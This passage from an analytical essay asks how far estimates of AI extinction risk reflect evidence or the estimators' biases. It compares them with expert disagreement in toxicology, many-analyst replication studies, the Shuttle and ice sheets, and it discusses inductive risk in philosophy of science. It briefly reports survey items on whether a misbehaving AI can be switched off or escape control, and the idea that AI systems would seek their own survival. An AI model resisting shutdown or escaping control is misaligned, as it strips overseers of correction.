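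The form of a question can matter even more. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in percentages gave human extinction by 2100 a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was lower by a factor of about 750,000. The experiment shows that many members of the public had no stable probability in mind, but not whether the examples or the format caused the difference, because both changed together. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly formed views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. As a reader replied, even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates a great deal.

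Specialists' forecasts can also be inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every job. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second by 2116.

### What selection does to an average

A field can have much higher estimates than the surrounding profession without anyone in it having reasoned badly. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and the other 100 put it at 30%. The average for the whole profession is 3.9%. Now suppose that 1% of the unworried researchers and 20% of the worried ones decide to work on preventing the catastrophe. The new field has 9 unworried members and 20 worried ones, and its average is

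(9 × 1% + 20 × 30%) ÷ 29 = 21%.

People who find an argument convincing will be overrepresented among those who act on it, whether the argument is good or bad. An outsider who takes the field's average for the profession's view will therefore be badly misled, even though nobody has changed their mind or let a wish affect a forecast. The calculation doesn't show whether 1% or 30% is closer to the truth.

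For the same reason, a wide spread of estimates does not show that preferences caused it. If one forecaster says 20% and another 0.12%, at least one has probably misjudged the evidence, but the difference does not show which. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the question or from imprecision. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimate that about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts comes from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Two people with the same vague belief can report different single numbers. Agreement would not prove much either, since a group that shares a blind spot will agree.

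To show that estimates depend on something other than evidence, researchers have to measure a trait of the people who make them and test whether it predicts their estimates.

### Employers, sex and politics

Researchers have studied whether judgments of the risks from chemicals and nuclear waste vary with who makes them. In the 1990s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed toxicologists and found that those in industry judged chemicals less dangerous than those in universities and government did. Among members of the British Toxicological Society, women were more likely than men to rate a range of risks to society as high. The toxicologists had similar training and access to the same scientific literature.

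Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and rated environmental risks higher overall. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see more danger in nuclear waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

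Slovic concluded in a 1999 review that worldviews, ideologies and values influence scientists' opinions about risk as well as the public's, especially when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Almost everyone who estimates the chance of extinction through AI works at or beyond those limits. The studies therefore support the psychological part of Cremer and Kemp's critique. They also show that the problem extends beyond speculative risks, since it affects toxicologists, who can run experiments on chemicals.

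The studies have two limits. An employer may influence a scientist's judgment, but scientists also choose their employers, and someone who already thinks pesticides are safe will be happier to work for a company that makes them. A difference between professions can also reflect knowledge, because biologists know more about what radiation does to cells and engineers know more about how storage casks fail. Differences between men and women with the same training are harder to explain by what they know.

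In the available figures on AI, working in industry rather than at a university makes less difference than one might expect. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in O'Donovan's survey, 3% of respondents in universities and 3% in industry named existential risk. Among people who work on AI safety, the particular institution seems to matter more. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, found that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations devoted to the subject, gave much higher estimates than the others.

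*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted, to find the sources of their disagreement. The experts rated their agreement with the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, much lower than academics at 3.27 and people in industry at 3.57. The sample included only about 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry, and the small difference between academia and industry could easily be chance.

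Field found two clusters of opinion, with some respondents seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that might escape control. The first group tended to want advanced AI sooner. Respondents who wanted it "soon" rated their agreement with the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. Whether an AI can be turned off is a factual question, so an expert's wishes about the future should not affect the answer. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to showing that preferences influence beliefs about risk. But the correlation could also arise because people who believe an off switch will always work have less reason to delay. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to record people's wishes before they formed a view about the switch, or change one and measure the effect on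 the other.

Field emphasises knowledge, since the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. But people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their lack of concern may explain their unfamiliarity. In the tournament and its follow-up, dozens of hours of exposure to the other side's arguments changed few minds, which gives some reason to doubt that better explanations would help.

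### Pressures in both directions

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect estimates of AI risk to be too high, partly because of who makes them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which gives them reason to think it could change the world for the worse. Forecasters overlap with the effective altruism movement, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. Scoring rules may raise estimates further. One common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report a figure from the upper part of their range.

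In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities build the community and produce knowledge at the same time. A newcomer may find arguments, colleagues, a job and a grant in the same network, where people take the danger to be serious. Social pressure on risk estimates is therefore plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues did not measure its effect on anyone's estimates. Close communities also form around well-founded concerns, so this one's existence does not show that its estimates are wrong.

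Self-selection can raise a group's average estimate without making any member biased, as in the calculation above, whereas identity signalling would bias individual estimates upwards. One sign of identity signalling would be that people give higher estimates in public than in anonymous surveys, but Narayanan and Kapoor offer no such comparison.

They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they find those reasons less persuasive and think that anyone who wants governments to restrict people's freedom must first justify the estimate. Requiring this may be fair in a political debate, but it does not help establish whether the estimates are too high.

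Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), supplies much of what they omit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, reviewed decades of experiments on human judgment. People estimate how often something happens by how easily they remember examples, and nobody remembers an extinction. Residents of flood plains treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst that can occur. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% probability, the chance that at least one occurs is

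1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%,

which is more than most people guess. Since humanity could die out in many different ways, this error would make the total risk look too small. Bystanders can mislead one another as well. In one experiment, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming from under a door, but only 10% did when two other people in the room calmly ignored it.

Some biases on the list raise the estimate. People greatly overestimate rare causes of death that newspapers like to report, and a machine uprising is highly newsworthy. They also tend to find a story more plausible when it contains more detail, although added detail can never make it more probable. In one study, professional analysts gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States than a separate group gave to a break in relations for any reason.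 The AI researchers in Grace's survey may have made the same mistake. Their median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction and 10% for AI causing extinction because people cannot control it, but the second outcome is one case of the first and so cannot be more likely.

Most of these experiments involved students or members of the public and were not about human extinction. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experimental work on the psychology of existential risk existed when he wrote. He also warned that readers who know the list can find a bias behind any conclusion they dislike, and he advised critics to show first that an opponent has the facts wrong. That advice applies both to people who dismiss high estimates as groupthink and to those who dismiss low ones as denial.

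Financial interest is another reason to expect low estimates from people who build AI. If industry toxicologists see less danger in chemicals, AI developers with shares in their companies might see less danger in AI. But the heads of AI companies don't fit this pattern well. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% in interviews, higher than the median AI researcher's. High estimates may also benefit executives, because investors may be drawn to a technology powerful enough to end civilisation. A financial interest is therefore a reason to suspect an estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

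### Did the field spare AI because it wanted AI?

Cremer and Kemp suspected that people like Ord advised making advanced AI safe rather than stopping it because they wanted it or believed it was inevitable. If their desire for AI was strong enough to rule out a halt, one would expect people who shared it to have kept opposing a halt as the danger came closer.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The same month, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He had helped found MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligent AI, and he still wanted the technology long after he began warning about it, but his fear eventually outweighed that wish. Others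 have since worked out what a halt would require, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to achieve one.

These calls do not prove what people wanted in 2021, because the people now asking for a halt are not always those Cremer and Kemp criticised, and a preference can weaken. The calls fit better with the other possibility Cremer and Kemp mentioned, that researchers thought nobody could stop AI. Once capable systems had alarmed the public and politicians, a pause seemed less hopeless, and more people asked for one. Greater fear of the systems would also have led more people to ask for a pause.

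Support for a halt is still far from universal in the field. The organisers of the 2026 summit asked attendees which risks and kinds of work deserved more resources, and one respondent complained that a slowdown or pause should have been a separate category. AI researchers in general are divided about speed. Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

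Cremer and Kemp's suspicion seems to fit company leaders best, since these leaders say there is a substantial chance of disaster but continue to build. But a leader who expects competitors to carry on may see no benefit in stopping alone, and may sincerely want a halt that binds everyone. How such a leader acts when a binding halt becomes possible would be better evidence of what they want than any probability they give in an interview.

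## Is established science subjective in the same way?

The usual reply to Cremer and Kemp is that all science involves personal judgment. This is partly a factual claim, and researchers have tested something close to it. In several large projects, organisers gave many teams of scientists the same data and question, then compared their answers. Because the teams had the same evidence, the differences came from their own choices and mistakes.

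### Red cards in football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off the field. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

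The organisers expressed each team's result as an odds ratio, here the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A value of 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, and in every case the odds were higher for darker-skinned players. The other nine teams found no significant difference.

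The 29 teams used different statistical methods and adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Twenty teams adjusted for a player's position, which makes sense because a defender has more occasion to foul than a goalkeeper. Others adjusted for height, age, league or the referee's country.

Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether the teams had found what they expected. Each team leader rated how likely the effect was before seeing the data, and these ratings correlated at only 0.14 with the results. When the leaders rated it again after their analyses, the correlation was 0.43, so they seem to have adjusted their beliefs to their results. With only 29 teams, though, a moderate influence of prior belief remains possible. Expertise also explained little of the variation in results. Among the nine most expert teams, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others,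 and their estimates varied about as much. Analysts also rated one another's methods without seeing the results, and the better-rated methods produced almost the same median estimate as the rest.

The full range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66, which rules out almost nothing. The middle 15 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39. After the teams had seen and debated one another's results, the leaders' beliefs varied much less, and 78% of the analysts agreed that dark-skinned players received more red cards for an unknown reason. Months of debate in the tournament on existential risk had no such effect.

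Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and blamed much of the spread on an unclear question, which the teams had interpreted in different ways. Differences between the questions in AI surveys cause a similar problem. Wording the question more precisely reduces this kind of spread, whatever the respondents' temperaments.

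### Brain scans

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, asked 70 teams for yes-or-no answers, whereas the teams in the football study had estimated the size of an effect. Each team received brain scans of 108 people making decisions that involved possible gains and losses. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular region of the brain. All but one of the teams had published this kind of research before, and the organisers told them to work as they normally would.

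The teams largely agreed about four of the nine hypotheses. Of the teams, 84% reported a significant result for one of these, and only 6% did for each of the other three. For the remaining five hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority. This figure would be 0% if all the teams agreed and 50% if they were evenly split.

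No two teams processed the scans in the same way. The organisers looked for choices that made a positive answer more likely and found three candidates: how much the processing blurred the images, which software the team used, and how it corrected for testing thousands of points in the brain at once. Each explained only about 2% to 4% of the variation in answers, and a further check did not consistently confirm the effects of the last two. Errors caused some of the differences. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced maps of brain activity that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of those teams had set up their statistical models wrongly.

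Most teams produced similar maps, even when they drew opposite yes-or-no conclusions from them. When the organisers combined the maps, they found a consistent pattern of activity that supported four of the nine hypotheses. Individual teams were therefore unreliable guides to a result that the field as a whole could largely agree on.

The project also tested how well researchers could predict its outcome. Before the results were published, researchers traded on what share of the teams would confirm each hypothesis. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, traders from the teams expected about 60% and outside researchers 69%, but the actual average was less than a third. The traders knew the methods, and many had just analysed the data themselves, but they were still far too optimistic. The organisers could detect this bias because they could compare the predictions with the actual figures.

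Agreement was somewhat better in a smaller exercise with another technique, fNIRS, which measures brain activity by shining near-infrared light into the head. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports 38 analyses of the same data, in which at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the subjects as a whole.

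### Immigration and the welfare state

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest disagreement. In the study, 161 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, worked in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used surveys from 31 countries, and 71 teams produced numerical results, from 1,253 statistical models.

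About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, meaning that more immigration went with less support. Another 17% were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. The teams also disagreed in their written conclusions. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of 89 conclusions (some teams drew two), supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12. The researchers knew they would be co-authors of the final paper whatever they found, so they had little incentive to produce a striking result.

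Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the estimates varied. They recorded every decision behind the models and analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise, beliefs and attitudes explained at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained.

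That last figure makes the results sound more arbitrary than they were. The analysis mostly considered decisions one at a time, and later work on the same data found that combinations of decisions matter much more. Most of the estimated effects were also small, including many from teams that disagreed about the direction of the effect. The published figures imply that the middle 80% of estimates fell within a band about an eighth of a standard deviation wide.

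Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, covering jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, so two teams could report different results and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The experiment shows what happens in that situation, but it can't separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about what the question means.

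### Did the teams find what they wanted?

Subjectivity also includes researchers' preferences, which worried Cremer and Kemp more than defensible choices of method. The immigration experiment offered a way to look for these preferences, because the organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether their governments should tighten or relax immigration laws. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to classify 31 of the 71 teams as favouring immigration and 9 as opposing it.

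On average, the teams that favoured immigration estimated that it had a more positive effect on support for social policy than the teams that opposed it did. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills and size, Borjas and Breznau put the difference at 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. About two-thirds of the difference came from combinations of five choices, including whether to count all immigrants in a country or only recent arrivals, and whether to use every country in the survey.

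Breznau had worked on the 2022 paper, which found no such effect. According to the new paper, this was because the earlier analysis held the teams' methods constant. If researchers' politics influence their choice of method, and the method influences the result, comparing only researchers who used the same method will hide the influence of politics. A study of whether wealthy parents help their children earn more would have the same problem if it compared only children who had attended the same schools.

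Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that an error in how the paper classified disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes their comment at length, they estimated 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all closely based on the original analysis. The effect also appears only after an adjustment for discipline, and they say the original paper gives no good reason why that adjustment should reveal it.

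Borjas and Breznau and their critics have the same data but disagree about whether researchers' preferences shape their findings. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the charge of a coding error false and see no need to change their conclusions. In the original paper, they tried 883 combinations of their own models and found an effect in 88% of them, by a lenient standard of significance. In the preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and judged all of them unreliable, which they take as a sign that the critics are biased.

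The evidence for an effect of politics is therefore weak. Only nine teams opposed immigration, so a few unusual analyses could change the result. Any effect is also modest, since the original model accounts for about 7% of the variation in the estimates, even though it includes the teams' disciplines, skills and size as well as their views. The three large experiments give strong evidence that scientists' choices affect their findings, but little evidence that their wishes do.

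### Chemical plants

The football and immigration teams could draw on thousands of observations. People who assess the risk of rare accidents have less data, and their estimates vary more. In the late 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised an exercise in which eleven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. About ten years later, seven teams assessed another ammonia facility in a second exercise, called ASSURANCE. In both, the teams had to decide which accidents to consider and estimate how often equipment would fail and how a gas cloud would spread.

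The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen could differ by orders of magnitude, even though ammonia storage is a familiar technology and engineers have long kept records of failing valves and pipes. But Lauridsen and colleagues found in their 2002 report on ASSURANCE that the teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on how to rank the accidents. A team that judged accidents by their consequences alone could produce a completely different ranking.

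Agreement on how hazards rank is enough for some decisions but not others. A plant manager deciding which hazard to deal with first can use a ranking that the assessors agree on. A planning authority that allows houses only where the yearly risk of death is below a fixed limit needs the actual number, and different teams would have drawn the boundary of the permitted area in different places.

### The Space Shuttle

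Risk estimates at NASA differed even more. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers.

Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. But of almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the risk down to about 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He suggested that the managers might have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or that they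 might have believed their figure, which would mean they were communicating very badly with their engineers.

The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews, or about one loss every 68 flights. If each flight had carried a 1 in 100 risk of loss, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

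This case supports both sides of the argument about speculative risks. Even in an established field, people who worked for the same organisation and knew the same machine disagreed by a factor of a thousand. That didn't make every estimate worthless, because the engineers were roughly right. But people could tell who was right only because they had a record of earlier rockets and, later, of the Shuttle itself.

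### Melting ice sheets

Climate scientists also rely on personal judgment where their models are weak. Computer models can't yet reliably predict how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will break up, so Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists for estimates. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), they combined the answers, giving more weight to specialists who had done well on test questions with known answers.

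If the world warms by 2 °C, the specialists' combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 centimetres. For 5 °C of warming, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Both high figures are a little over three times the median. The specialists' uncertainty had grown since the UN climate panel's 2013 assessment, mainly because researchers had become less sure how moving ice behaves, so greater uncertainty can be a sign that a field is learning.

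Nobody has observed the ice sheets in a world 5 °C warmer, so this estimate is partly speculative too. But satellites measure how much ice Greenland and Antarctica lose, and scientists can compare the forecasts with those measurements long before 2100.

### How the spreads compare

The table sets these disagreements beside two of the gaps in estimates of AI risk.

| What people estimated | How far they differed | What they could check against |
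|---|---|---|
| Skin tone and red cards | Middle half of odds ratios from 1.21 to 1.39 | Records of more matches |
| Brain activity during decisions | On average, 20% of teams contradicted the majority | Scans of more people |
| Immigration and support for social policy | 25% of estimates significantly negative, 17% significantly positive | Surveys from more years and countries |
| Accidents at an ammonia plant | Up to orders of magnitude | Failure records for similar equipment |
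| Loss of a space shuttle | 1,000-fold between managers and engineers | Earlier rockets and later flights |
| Ice-sheet contribution to sea level by 2100 | 95th percentile about three times the median | Yearly satellite measurements |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | Middle half from 0.25% to 12%, or 48-fold | No past case |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (two opposed groups, 2023) | Medians of 0.12% and 20%, or 167-fold | No past case |

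These measures are not strictly comparable. An odds ratio describes an average over many thousands of encounters between players and referees, whereas an extinction estimate gives the chance of a single event. Ratios also make disagreements about small probabilities look large, since 0.01% and 1% are a hundredfold apart but differ by less than one percentage point. The organisers of the 2023 project also deliberately chose people who disagreed, which no many-team experiment did.

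Even so, the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap between the football analysts and the AI experts. In the middle half of the football teams' estimates, the highest is only 15% above the lowest, while in the AI experts' middle half it is 48 times the lowest. The closest comparisons to the AI estimates are the chemical plants and the Shuttle, where people also had to estimate the probability of a rare disaster. The many-team experiments also come from fields with noisy data and loosely defined concepts, so they probably overstate the role of judgment in much of physics or astronomy. Astronomers' calculations for asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, depended little on a researcher's outlook.

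All science involves judgment, but the amount varies between fields. Large disagreements occur in established fields as well as in AI, but researchers in established fields have better ways to find out who is wrong.

One of these is shared data. When the football analysts compared results, a team leader reran some of the analyses and found that adjusting for a player's club and league might have removed the effect for some teams. The data recorded only each player's current club, but many players had changed clubs during their careers, so the analysts doubted whether the adjustment made sense. Ten teams then reran their models without it. The two groups that debated AI in 2023 also traced their disagreement to different assumptions, but they had no common data set to test them on.

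Researchers in established fields can also repeat a study. Another season of football or another hundred brain scans would reduce the influence of chance, and a new team can make different choices. Combining many analyses averages out errors that go in different directions, as it did with the brain maps. Pooling forecasts of extinction can do this too, but it adds no new observations of the event, and the average still depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. In any field, repetition does not remove an error that everyone shares.

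The most important difference is whether people have observed the outcomes. The brain researchers learned that they had been too optimistic, and the Shuttle's record discredited the managers' figure. The chemical plants and the ice sheets lie between these cases and AI. An assessor may never see the worst accident at a particular plant, but can count how often similar valves fail and measure how gas spreads. These observations test parts of the estimate, but assessors still have to use judgment to connect them. In estimates of extinction caused by AI, the main disputed parts concern a machine more capable than any person, and nobody could observe one when the 2022 and 2023 groups made their estimates.

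## When does a researcher's judgment discredit a result?

Scientists' choices affect their results even in established fields, so a critic of AI risk research must show more than that an estimate reflects its author. Cremer and Kemp's sentence about preferences, biases and imagination describes where risk estimates come from. Whether those origins discredit the estimates depends on how the researcher's judgment affected the result.

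### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure anyway because it explained which compounds benzene can form. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from how well the evidence supports it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* recounts. A researcher might first worry about AI because of a novel and later find good arguments for worrying.

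Origins do matter when a person offers little except their own word. A thermometer that has stuck at 20 °C shows 20 °C in a warm room and in a cold one, so nobody learns anything about the room by reading it. A debunking argument applies the same reasoning to beliefs:

1. Something other than the facts, such as a wish or a salary, caused the belief.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
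3. The person has no independent support for it.
4. Therefore, the fact that this person believes it is no reason to think it true.

Even a successful debunking argument does not show that a belief is false, since a thermometer stuck at 20 °C may be in a room that happens to be at 20 °C. If a critic debunked a 5% estimate of the risk of extinction through AI, readers would have to ignore the estimate, but they would not have learned that the risk is below 5%.

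The second premise is usually the hardest to establish. May (2021), in *Bias in Science*, gives an example of suitable evidence from a study of mostly government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Of the trials published before 2000, 57% reported an effect. After 2000, when researchers had to register their plans publicly before collecting data, only 8% did. The earlier researchers were freer to measure many outcomes and report the most successful. If the later treatments were as promising as the earlier ones, about six in seven of the earlier successes depended on that freedom. A reader can therefore distrust an old positive result without finding a mistake in it, because the old method often produced positive results whether or not the treatment worked.

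The surveys of AI researchers contain no such comparison. They show that estimates vary between groups, and Field found that people who wanted advanced AI soon were more confident in the off switch. These findings support the first premise at most. To support the second, a critic would need evidence that the same people would have given the same number if the facts about AI had been different. The third premise is also doubtful when an author publishes arguments for an estimate, because readers can check the arguments without trusting the author.

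A researcher's wishes don't always discredit a result either. May uses "motivated reasoning" for any reasoning that a person's goals shape, including the goal of being accurate. Before the 1990s, many researchers who studied divorce looked only for harm to children. Researchers with feminist values were the ones who looked for neutral or good effects as well. Their values led them to a neglected question, but they could still have found an answer they didn't want. Values become a problem when they "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion", a phrase May takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

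### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers mostly agree that values may influence which problems scientists study and how people use the results. They disagree about the two stages in between, gathering evidence and accepting a hypothesis. According to the value-free ideal, scientists should keep moral, political and personal values out of those stages as far as possible. They may still prefer a theory for its accuracy, simplicity or fit with other knowledge, because many philosophers take these qualities as signs of truth.

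The best-known argument against the ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner thought little of the common argument that scientists are human and therefore full of predilections. A defender of the ideal can agree with that and answer that scientists should suppress their predilections at work, but Rudner's own argument applies even to a scientist who manages this.

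A short calculation shows how the cost of a mistake sets the threshold. Suppose that a batch is safe with probability p, that accepting a dangerous batch costs L, and that rejecting a safe one costs M. Accepting the batch has the lower expected cost if

(1 − p) × L < p × M, or p > L ÷ (L + M).

If selling bad buckles costs 4 times as much as scrapping good ones, the manufacturer should accept a batch when it is more than 80% likely to be sound. If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the threshold rises to 99.9%. An inspector who is 95% sure that each batch is sound should accept the buckles and reject the drug. The inspector's values affect the decision but not the estimated probability that a batch is sound.

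Ignoring a real danger from AI is a worse mistake than acting on a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should act once the probability of disaster exceeds 1%, while someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should wait until the probability exceeds 10%. If both believe the probability is 5%, only the first will call AI an urgent threat. They agree about the facts, so their disagreement is not evidence that either has let a wish distort a forecast.

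Rudner also mentioned a speculative catastrophe of his own time, that the first atomic explosion might set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that this would not happen, why they had thought that probability high enough, and whether they had consciously asked the question at all.

### Reporting a probability instead

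The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the laboratory only declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, it can't serve both of them well, because a standard strict enough for children would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If it reports a probability instead, each of them can apply their own threshold.

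Jeffrey makes a similar point about ice on a lake. Two people can share a forecast that the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If one of them thinks getting wet is no worse than skating is good, that person should try to skate. By the same calculation, the other should stay on the shore if they think getting wet is more than four times as bad as skating is good.

His proposal suits research on catastrophic risks, since Ord and Carlsmith both published probabilities. It also shows one way good intentions can spoil an estimate. Suppose a researcher believes that the risk is 5% but reports 20%, because underestimating it would be worse than overestimating it. A government that already allowed for this when it set its threshold for action at 10% will now act, although a 5% risk would not justify action. The researcher has added a second layer of caution without the government's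 knowledge.

Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has again decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities. A forecaster can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence, but they still have to decide when to stop checking the number before publishing it, and the consequences of a mistake bear on that decision.

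The philosopher Isaac Levi offered another defence of the value-free ideal. He argued that scientists adopt their profession's standards of proof, such as the convention of calling a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. The profession may have relied on values when it chose the standard, but individual scientists need not consult their own. This defence works less well for research on human extinction. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field has not settled how probable a threat must be before it counts as an existential risk, so each team has to choose for itself.

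### Values that stand in for evidence

Values can also influence research long before anyone reports a probability. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives the example of a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave rats different doses for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups of researchers re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Anyone who classifies a doubtful slide risks missing a real tumour, which makes dioxin look safer and leads to weak regulation, or seeing one that is not there, which leads to needless regulation. One re-examination, sponsored by industry, helped opponents of strict rules weaken Maine's water-quality standards.

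Douglas argues that if the scientists had to report their uncertainty about every slide, they would also have to estimate that uncertainty, and would often lack the means. For instance, researchers who study causes of death rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody knows exactly how unreliable.

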